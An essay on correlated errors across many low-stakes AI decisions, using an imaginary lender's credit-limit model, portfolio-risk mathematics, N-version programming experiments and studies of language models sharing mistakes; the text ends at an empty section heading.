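# Correlated errors across many low-stakes AI decisions

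## Small decisions, shared errors and the order of delegation

Many organisations now let AI systems make individually minor decisions, such as whether to raise a customer's credit limit, whether to take down a post, or how much fertilizer to put on a field. A mistake in any one of them does little harm, and someone can usually correct it. But a single system often makes all the decisions of a given kind, so one fault can cause errors in a great many of them at once. These errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together because they have a common cause. The subject draws on computer security, economics, statistics and philosophy, and it bears on which decisions people should hand to AI first.

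The running example here is an imaginary lender with several million cardholders. Its AI system reviews every account each month and raises, lowers or keeps the credit limit, the most that a customer may owe on a card. Real lenders are not far from this. The Latin American digital bank Nubank has 135 million customers and runs one risk model, nuFormer, in its largest credit segment in Brazil, according to its *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026). A month earlier, Nubank (2026) counted 17 generations of models for limit increases alone. The bank credits AI with higher limits for some clients and, as Bloomberg Government's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients' Credit-Card Limits* (2025) reported, with higher revenue and profit. The faults described below are the imaginary lender's, not Nubank's.

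### Stakes, reversibility, verifiability

The stakes of a decision are how much harm an error in it would do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI systems should pass tasks to one another, uses "criticality" for roughly the same thing and distinguishes it from reversibility and verifiability. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a decision. A drafted email is easy to discard, but a sent email or an executed trade is hard to undo. Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the result, so it is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research.

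A change to one credit limit has low stakes. If the limit is too high, the lender may lose a modest sum, and if it is too low, the customer is annoyed and perhaps uses another card. The decision is also mostly reversible, since the lender can cut the limit next month, though it cannot undo what the customer has already spent. The decision is weakest on verifiability, because nobody can tell whether a limit is right just by looking at it. The lender learns something months later, when the customer repays or fails to, but if it refused an increase, it never finds out how the customer would have handled the larger sum.

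A low-stakes decision is one whose error, by itself, does little harm and can be corrected. A decision class is all the decisions of one kind that the same system makes, such as every credit-limit decision of one lender. The distinction matters because a lender that adopts a model chooses a way of setting all its credit limits, rather than choosing each limit separately. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI model Claude should behave, applies the same idea to Claude's responses. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices". It also warns that errors can compound or repeat across conversations, which may make them harder to correct.

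### Three kinds of error

Some of the lender's errors are unrelated to one another. One customer's limit is wrong because an employer reported a salary late, another's because the customer shares a name with someone who defaulted. Some of these errors raise a limit and others lower one, so over millions of accounts they tend to cancel, and the total of all limits hardly changes. Individual customers still have the wrong limit. The costs don't cancel either, because a limit that is too high and one that is too low can both lose money. But over so many accounts, the total cost varies little relative to the size of the business, so the lender can forecast it quite closely and budget for it.

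More accounts do not help when a bias is constant, because every error points the same way and the total grows in proportion to the number of customers affected. For example, a model might always set limits somewhat too low for people with irregular incomes because its training data described mostly salaried workers. This bias may be expensive or unfair, but it stays about the same size each month, so a lender that compares limits with repayments across many such customers has a fair chance of measuring and correcting it.

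Now suppose that a software update changes the format of the income field and the model begins to treat monthly pay as weekly pay, or that a relief programme pauses loan repayments and accounts in serious trouble look healthy in the data. A shared fault of this kind is absent in most months, and the model's record looks excellent. When it occurs, limits across the whole book move in the same direction. Averaged over many years, it may cost less than the constant bias, but the cost comes all at once. A long run of good months provides little evidence about the fault if the triggering condition never occurred in those months.

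The line between a bias and a shared fault depends partly on what people know. To a manager deciding whether to deploy the model, an unmeasured bias is like a shared fault because it may or may not exist, and if it does, it affects everyone it applies to. Once the lender has measured the bias, it becomes a known cost and adds nothing to error correlation, which is how much more likely one decision is to be wrong given that another is wrong. When a shared fault is possible, one wrong limit gives the lender reason to suspect thousands of others, but if the lender already knows what share of its limits are wrong, it learns nothing about the rest by finding one more.

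### Two kinds of correlation

Writers on AI use "correlated errors" for two different things. Correlation across cases concerns one model making many decisions, and means that if a lender's model is wrong about one customer, Ana, it is more likely to be wrong about another, Bruno. Correlation across models concerns many models judging the same case, and means that if one lender's model is wrong about Ana, another lender's model is more likely to be wrong about her too.

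Either can exist without the other. If every lender in a country buys the same model, and all its errors are separate, then Ana, whom the model misjudges, gets the same wrong answer wherever she applies, yet the number of misjudged people stays steady from year to year. If instead every lender builds its own model and one of them suffers the faulty update, thousands of that lender's customers receive a wrong limit on the same day, but each can go to a competitor.

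*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, sums up the usual worry by saying that when institutions share a model, its errors become perfectly correlated across contexts. This is true almost by definition for the same applicant at different institutions, since the same model with the same input will normally give the same output. It doesn't follow that the model's errors on different applicants are correlated, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

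*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models and found that they agree with each other more than they agree with the truth. This pattern was stronger among larger models and among models from the same company. More accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes. These findings matter to anyone who plans to have one model check another, but a lender can't use them to work out how many of its own credit limits will go wrong in the same month.

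Two good models will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show shared error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore separates agreement between predictions from joint error, where the predictions are wrong together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on choices about what independence would have looked like and which models and test items to compare.

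Some arguments about AI risk depend on correlation across cases, and others on correlation across models. Correlation across cases underlies the argument that a class of decisions can cause far larger losses in a bad year than in an average one. It also underlies the worry that a lender or platform could reverse any one of its decisions but not all of them together. Systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person, depends on correlation across models. So does Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's theorem that firms sharing a more accurate algorithm can end up with worse decisions overall.

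Sometimes errors are correlated both across cases and across models. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that take their fertilizer doses from machine-learning systems. One model's errors add up across all the farms that use it, which is correlation across cases. Under the study's assumptions, a standard index of market concentration captures the resulting risk. If different models also share errors, the calculation has to include the correlation between their errors as well as their market shares.

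### Monoculture, from crops to credit

Monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models that share parts. The word comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop. The standard cautionary example is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when one rot destroyed genetically identical plants. Biologists had applied the word to computers by early 2002. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* about an "electronic monoculture" that improves communication and raises the risk of contagion.

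The best-known statement came a year later in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows. By one estimate cited in the paper, Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper's reasoning fits AI decisions rather well. Geer and colleagues wrote that spare machines protect against random faults because one machine can take over when another fails. But spare machines with the same vulnerability don't help against an attack that can reach them all. Protecting against that requires machines of different kinds.

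The term "monoculture" spread from computer security to decisions about people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers and lenders that screen applicants with the same algorithm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They note that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had already compared converging methods of credit assessment to a farm monoculture, vulnerable to one unanticipated bug.

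The comparison is suggestive but proves nothing about AI, and the argument about software monocultures is itself disputed. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the reasoning of the 2003 report, which he co-wrote. First, computers that run the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise. Third, two varieties are little better than one, whereas South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and defended a software monoculture as a sensible choice, provided that automated methods introduce some diversity into it.

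Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded by a quick analogy with agriculture, and after working through the objections they conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. One advantage, they suggest, is that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes trace back to a single algorithm.

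The comparison with the potato understates the risk from the lender's model in one way and overstates it in another. Blight has to spread from plant to plant, while a fault in a model is present from the start in every decision it touches, without any attacker or pathogen. On the other hand, a rotten crop can't be restored, but the lender can correct every later decision by repairing its model once, and it can reset many of the limits it got wrong. Whether AI decisions are in more or less danger than crops therefore depends on how often their errors share a cause, how long a shared error goes unnoticed, and how much of the damage people can still undo once they notice it.

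### Which decisions to hand over first

Most advice on giving authority to AI amounts to starting with decisions that do little harm if wrong, are easy to check and can be reversed, then moving on to more important ones as the system builds up a good record. For example, in a blog post that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to start small and to use AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, only for low-risk tasks. Anthropic likewise intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

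There are good reasons for the rule. People can learn how a system performs in real use only by using it, so it is sensible to start where mistakes do little harm. A lender that begins with small limits will find out about the late salaries and the confused names long before it lets the system handle mortgages. Decisions that are easy to check require less trust in the system, and reversible ones leave time to respond to errors.

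Human attention is also scarce, and staff who read every change to a credit limit would have little time left for the cases that could ruin someone. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration may skip the elaborate safeguards, because the overhead could otherwise exceed the value of the task. Waiting also has drawbacks. Nubank maintains that its more precise model lets it lend safely to people whom coarser models would have turned away, and the people whose judgment AI replaces make mistakes too.

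The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a careful argument in *Low stakes alignment* for treating low-stakes decisions as a safer place to begin. When conditions change, a system may behave badly for a while, but it adapts as its developers keep retraining it on the decisions that actually come up. If the stakes are low, the system's mistakes during this period do little harm, so nobody has to foresee every problem.

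But Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any *small number* of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In the formal version, the total damage that the system can do before retraining catches up must be small. The imaginary lender could easily fail this test. Each of its limits is trivial, but its system may reset several million of them before anyone notices a fault, let alone fixes it. Christiano also acknowledges that a world in which every single decision is low-stakes could still be very risky, because things might deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes that people do not understand.

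The everyday version of the rule drops this condition and grades decisions one at a time. Graded that way, credit limits are among the first decisions to delegate, along with many others that organisations make in enormous numbers and would like to give to a single model. The rule still works when one model makes all the decisions if its errors are independent, because many small losses add up to a total that the lender can predict and afford. But if a shared fault can affect the whole class of decisions before anyone notices it, the cost of one mistake is a poor guide to the cost of delegating. How poor a guide it is depends on the number of decisions and how strongly their errors are correlated.

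## How correlation changes the total damage

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and every error costs $100. On average, 10,000 decisions go wrong each year, for a loss of $1 million. Correlation changes how far the loss in any one year can stray from $1 million, but it doesn't change the average. The expected number of errors is the sum of a million 1% chances, whether or not the errors occur together.

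The lender loses an average of $1 million a year whether the errors are independent or perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the annual loss stays very close to that average. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically lies from the average, is about $10,000, and a loss above $1.03 million would occur less than once in 700 years. If the decisions are instead all right or all wrong together, the lender loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining one.

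### An error rate that varies

Credit analysts have long needed to describe the cases between those extremes, because a bank has to know how many of its borrowers might default in the same year. One of their standard tools is the Bernoulli mixture model, which Frey and McNeil (2003) analyse in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*. In this model, each borrower's chance of default depends on shared conditions, such as the state of the economy, but given those conditions the borrowers default independently. The same model works for AI decisions, with wrong decisions in place of defaults.

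Let P be the error rate in a given year. It varies around a long-run average p, here 1%, and within the year each decision goes wrong independently with probability P. Any two decisions are then both wrong with probability P², which averages out over the years to E(P²). With independent errors the figure would be p². The gap between E(P²) and p² is the variance of P, so the more the error rate moves around, the more often errors coincide. Dividing that variance by p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong decision, gives the error correlation:

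ρ = Var(P) / (p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if the error rate never changes, and 1 if the decisions in any given year are either all correct or all wrong. In between, if one decision is wrong, the chance that another in the same year is wrong rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.01, it rises to 1.99%.

The share of decisions that go wrong in a year varies for two reasons. Even if P stayed the same, luck would make some years slightly worse than others, and this adds p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n to the variance, where n is the number of decisions. The movement of P itself adds Var(P), which equals p(1 − p)ρ. Together:

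variance of the share of errors = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the part due to luck shrinks towards zero but the part due to ρ does not, so adding decisions eventually stops helping. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find a similar floor for fleets of AI agents built on one model. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst given share of cases, stays above a certain level however large the fleet becomes. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result concerns whether a floor exists, not how high it is.

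For the portfolio of a million decisions, the formula gives these figures:

| Error correlation ρ | Expected loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Effective number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | $1 million | $14,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | $1 million | $100,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | $1 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | $1 million | $3.1 million | 10 |
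| 1 | $1 million | $9.9 million | 1 |

Over a million decisions, a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the total damage a hundred times larger than if the errors were independent, though it would look negligible between any two decisions. Independent chance and the shared cause contribute equally to the variance when ρ is one in a million, so with this many decisions almost any correlation will account for most of the variation.

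### The effective number of decisions

The last column of the table gives the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary as much as that of the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A million decisions with ρ = 0.01 count as about 100 independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so ten million decisions would also count as about 100.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of information sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent sources. The rating agency Moody's applied the same idea in its diversity score, which treats bonds from one industry as related and bonds from different industries as independent. In an example from HKUST's lecture notes *Mixture models for modeling default correction*, a portfolio of 60 bonds has a score of 36,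 so Moody's would model it as 36 independent bonds, each correspondingly larger. When the bonds are all alike, the notes' general formula for the score reduces to the one above.

A million decisions with $100 at stake in each and ρ = 0.01 have the same expected loss, and the same standard deviation, as 100 independent decisions with $1 million at stake in each. The total at stake is $100 million in both cases. This is a problem for anyone who grades decisions by their individual stakes, because few organisations would call a million-dollar decision low-stakes and hand it to a new system without review.

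A more accurate system can also be riskier. Suppose a model replaces clerks who make independent errors 1% of the time, and it errs half as often but with ρ = 0.01. The expected loss falls from $1 million to $500,000, but the standard deviation rises from $10,000 to about $700,000. Real clerks share manuals, training and managers, so their errors are also correlated and the actual increase in standard deviation would be smaller. *The Flattening*, a student prize essay by Hatmi (2026), applies the same variance formula to a simulated company whose employees defer to AI. Average errors fall by 38% and worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%, but these results follow from Hatmi's assumptions and are not evidence about real companies.

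### Equal correlation, different bad years

Two patterns of errors can produce losses with the same standard deviation but very different worst years. For example, both of the following patterns have an average error rate of 1% and ρ = 0.01. In one, about half of all years have almost no errors and the others have an error rate of just under 2%, so the loss never goes much above $2 million. In the other, the error rate is 0.9% in 99 years out of 100 and 10.9% in the remaining year, when the loss reaches $10.9 million. The beta distribution, a smooth curve that analysts often use for P, falls between them, with a loss above $4.6 million about once a century.

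How much the shape of the distribution matters in practice is not entirely clear. *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios* (Doria, Luciano and Semeraro, 2022) models defaults among credit card holders with a beta distribution. It justifies the choice with an earlier conclusion that, once p and ρ are fixed, the shape seems to matter only beyond the 99th percentile. But *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) found that, for 100 loans with an average default rate of 26.6% and a correlation of one sixth, the number of defaults at the 95th percentile could be anywhere from 26 to 100. The beta distribution put it at 62.

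These results are compatible if the reassuring one applies to the smooth distributions that analysts normally fit and the alarming one to every mathematically possible distribution. A fault that is absent in most years and then affects a tenth of all decisions does not produce a smooth distribution. For an AI system with such a fault, ρ is enough to show that independence is a bad assumption, but a lender estimating its worst year also has to ask what could go wrong and how many decisions it would affect.

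### Evidence of bias and evidence of correlation

A known, constant bias raises the average loss but barely changes the spread. If the model's error rate is 1.5% every year instead of 1%, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the standard deviation is still only about $12,000. An intermittent fault can multiply the spread by a hundred without changing the average.

The lender can find the bias by checking many decisions. Among 10,000 checked decisions it would expect about 150 errors instead of 100, and chance alone moves that count by only about 10, so the difference is easy to see. Finding the correlation requires data from many periods. The estimator in the HKUST notes divides the variance of the yearly failure rates by p(1 − p), so each year contributes one data point, whether it contains a thousand decisions or a million. Monthly figures give more points, though neighbouring months often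 share the same conditions.

If a fault occurs in one year out of a hundred, a lender has about a 90% chance of not seeing it in its first ten years. A lender that hasn't seen the fault would estimate ρ to be close to zero. Banks have the same problem with loans. Frey and McNeil warn that small changes in the assumed dependence between borrowers can greatly change the largest losses, while data on credit losses are too scarce to settle which assumption is right. A lender with an AI system has an advantage over these banks because it can run its model on altered inputs, such as monthly pay entered as weekly pay, without waiting for the alteration to happen.

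### When harm grows faster than the number of errors

So far each error has cost $100 no matter how many others there were, which is often unrealistic. A few thousand credit limits that are too high are a nuisance for a lender, but several hundred thousand might use up the capital it needs to stay in business.

Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of errors, so that 10,000 errors still cost $1 million but 20,000 cost $4 million. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so positive correlation now raises the expected harm by raising the variance. The expected harm is $1.0001 million with independent errors and $1.99 million with ρ = 0.01. In the pattern with one bad year per century, an ordinary year costs about $0.8 million and the bad year costs $119 million, which accounts for more than half of the long-run average.

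For a large number of decisions with error rate p and correlation ρ between errors, correlation multiplies expected harm by about 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. When ρ equals p, expected harm roughly doubles. If ρ is 0.01 and p is 0.001, expected harm is about eleven times what it would be with independent errors. Correlation can therefore matter even when the error rate is low, and a comparison of average harms and benefits can go wrong if it multiplies the harm from one error by the expected number of errors.

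The square is only a convenient example, and real harm may rise in steps, for instance when complaints exceed what the staff can handle. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. A thousand errors with one cause may need only one investigation and one repair, whereas a thousand unrelated errors need a thousand of each. In such cases correlation lowers the expected cost. It also lowers the expected cost to an owner whose losses stop at some limit, such as bankruptcy, but creditors or customers bear the losses beyond that limit.

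### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into correlated errors when they tried to build reliable systems from several unreliable programs. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two out of three will rarely be wrong on the same input. The same mathematics applies to correlation across programs as to correlation across cases.

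Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested independence directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be admitted to the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

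Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision.

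The experiment covered one problem and used short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism from supporters of N-version programming was inaccurate. The original paper concluded that several programs may be less reliable together than the assumption of independence predicts, but it did not conclude that the method was useless.

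Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all potential programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging this over inputs gives the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

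This is the calculation that gave ρ earlier, with the difficulty of the input in place of the year's error rate. But hard cases alone do not make a lender's yearly losses swing. If applicants with irregular incomes are hard to judge but make up the same share of applications every year, the model misjudges about the same number of them. The yearly total swings only if the mix changes, as it might in a recession that leaves many more people with irregular incomes.

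Even rare shared failures can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. In one hypothetical population of programs, Eckhardt and Lee set the average failure rate at 2 in 10,000 and had up to 10% of programs fail on a small share of inputs. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the shared failures, it takes seventeen programs to get below that rate. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could capture these effects, for much the same reason that ρ alone does not determine a lender's worst year.

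*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Among the 48 programs admitted, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points, a mistake that appeared in all three programming languages. Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, though much of the gain came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did little against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested three-way votes on 224 other programming problems. The votes achieved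 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model.

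## Why AI decisions go wrong together, and how strongly

The common cause of correlated errors in an AI system may be the model, its instructions and settings, an update, its training data, its input data, or its supplier. Some of these causes link only the decisions of one lender's model, while others also link the decisions of different lenders' models.

### Causes inside one system

Training a model fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company that runs the model then copies them to every machine. In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement that Simon Willison reposted, that the model's quality could not have drifted because tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging file. If such a file contains a fault, every server has it. Identical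 weights therefore link all the decisions of one model, including those it makes for different organisations.

Copies of a model can still answer the same question differently. Language models normally pick each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the answers from commercial services vary even with this random choice switched off. This variation does little to stop copies from making the same errors. If a model misreads a certain kind of payslip nine times out of ten, about 900 of every 1,000 customers with that payslip get a wrong limit, and chance only determines which customers they are.

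In *The Same Dice*, a November 2026 experiment by Artificial Wasteland, forty fresh copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all forty picked 37. In another round, each copy had to pick a number that few of the others would. Most looked for a source of randomness and found a session identifier, a code in the text around their task. But every copy had the same identifier, and 18 of the 40 picked 60. Forty random picks would produce about eight matching pairs, while those 18 answers alone produce 153. Copies with a private source of randomness, such as a code of their own, matched about as often as random picks would.

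No number from 1 to 100 is wrong, so the experiment measured identical choices rather than errors. The copies converged on 37 without any dice and on 60 because of a detail in their shared context, which helps separate two causes of agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* summarizes a similar finding about programming by Wu and colleagues (2024). The code that a language model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and neither more randomness nor a different prompt fixes this. A company that asks one model for a thousand small programs may well find the same weakness in many of them.

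The risk that errors repeat across conversations is one reason Anthropic wants Claude to be slow to take actions on its own judgment, such as alerting the authorities when it finds evidence of fraud at the company it is working for. The January 2026 constitution attributes this risk to the scale at which Claude operates and the institutional and legal weight of its actions. Shared weights are the obvious reason one misjudgment would recur, though the constitution does not say that copies with the same weights make correlated choices.

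A lender also adds its own shared parts, such as the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every account) and the threshold (the risk score above which the system refuses an increase). A badly worded instruction about people with two jobs affects every such customer. A slightly wrong threshold affects only customers whose scores are near it, but it shifts all of their decisions in the same direction. These faults normally stay within one lender, unless a vendor ships the same default settings to all its clients.

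Different models can also fail together when they share a bad instruction. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, gave language models severely conflicting instructions and found that joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent. Milder faults in shared instructions had no clear effect. This was a stress test, so it does not show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

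A faulty update is especially dangerous because it can change the error rate overnight for every account, while a system that stays the same has about the same error rate every month if the mix of customers is steady. The old version's good record is little evidence about the new one. If the lender updates its own system, only its own decisions suffer, but a company that supplies models to many lenders can change all their decisions on the same day.

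### Causes that reach several systems

Developers of different models train them on much of the same public internet, so the models can learn the same false beliefs. Such a belief affects a model's decisions wherever it is relevant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data, similar designs and similar fine-tuning on human feedback as possible reasons why models from different companies make similar forecasting errors. The study does not separate these causes, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the data.

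Bad upstream data can do harm no matter how good the models are. If a credit bureau marks paused loans as fully up to date, every lender that relies on its reports will overrate many borrowers at once, and the lenders will probably overrate the same borrowers. The errors are therefore correlated both across cases and across models.

Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested the effect with eight commercial model services and 1,677 synthetic tasks, such as doing arithmetic and extracting information. Each task contained a planted error, and a service passed only if it returned the exact repair in the required form. In one condition, all eight services received the same version of the error. In the other, each received a randomly chosen version from the same pool.

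The average failure rate hardly differed, at 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with the same version. But the number of tasks on which all eight services failed rose from 77 to 117 (4.6% to 7.0%). A company that watched only the average would have missed this change. The evidence is not strong. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation, partly because its main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and Zinner compared the averages and the all-eight failures only afterwards. The share of tasks on which at least half the services failed fell slightly.

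A shared supplier can pass on faults in weights, settings, updates or data, and its customers may not know they share it. On one public leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports no publicly stated connection between the two. A lender using one model to check the other would have missed nearly all the mistakes on those questions, because the answers matched.

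Company names are a poor guide to which models fail together. When Zinner grouped 127 models from six families by their failures, the groups bore almost no relation to the companies that had developed the models. The match was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. A lender that uses models from three vendors therefore can't assume that their errors are independent.

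### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with about 13% and 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random.

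More accurate models agreed more often. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds only two percentage points on Helm and about seven on Hugging Face. A lender that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should see fewer errors, but when both models are wrong, they will more often be wrong in the same way. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

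These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so none of them is a value of ρ. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 70% of those who miss the question and the other two attract 15% each. Two models with nothing else in common would then agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong, which is much closer to the 60% on Helm than to the 33% from random guessing.

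A third dataset is closer to real decisions. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. However, these errors were measured against human ratings, which may be wrong. If a person underrates a good candidate, every model that rates the candidate correctly appears to make the same error.

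The study also tested using one model to judge another, which companies often do because human graders are slow and expensive. The researchers treated the judge's answers as the answer key. Whenever both models made the same mistake, the judge marked it correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one wrong. A lender that uses a better model to check a weaker one's credit limits would therefore count too few errors, missing those that both models share.

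*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured errors in probabilities instead of answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, estimated the probability of a yes for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

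This figure is hard to interpret because every model's error depends on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would miss by 0.5 in the same direction on each question, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no false belief. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias.

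### How much of this is difficulty

Models may fail together because some questions are hard, as programmers do in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Zinner tried to remove this effect from data on 395 models and 27,842 questions, starting with chance-adjusted agreement, a measure of the kind Goel and colleagues developed. It is near 0 when two models fail together no more often than their separate failure rates would suggest. The median across pairs of models was 0.498.

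Zinner then fitted a two-parameter item response model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each model a chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The residual is the difference between this predicted chance and the actual result. Two weak models that fail a question nearly every model fails have residuals close to zero, while two strong models that fail an easy question have large residuals with the same sign. The median correlation between two models' residuals was −0.018.

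Shared difficulty can therefore account for most of the agreement in these data. In a newer test, ten models answered 1,500 fresh questions, and models from different families showed a small positive dependence that shared difficulty did not explain (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). This test avoided a weakness of the older data, in which only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

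The adjustment estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so "difficulty" covers more here than it does in everyday speech. Suppose every developer had trained on the same false web page, and every model therefore got a certain question wrong. The adjustment would count the question as very hard and remove the shared error from the residuals. The residuals mostly measure whether particular pairs of models fail together more than the whole group does, and this tends to average out near zero. The result is good evidence against hidden subgroups of models that share their own faults, but much weaker evidence against a fault that all the models share. Zinner does not present it as proof of independence.

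A lender that wants a second model to catch the first one's errors should look at the unadjusted figure. If both models misjudge the same customers, the second offers no protection, whatever the reason. The reason matters when the lender tries to fix the problem. If the cases are hard because the application form leaves out important facts, another vendor's model won't help, but asking for more documents might. If the models have all learned the same false pattern, more documents may not help, and the lender needs a human reviewer or a model trained differently.

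The cause also matters for whether AI has made errors more correlated than they were before. Replacing human loan officers with models may add little correlation if the officers get the same cases wrong, but the correlation is new if only models get those cases wrong. Comparing models only with each other can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Are people any more independent?

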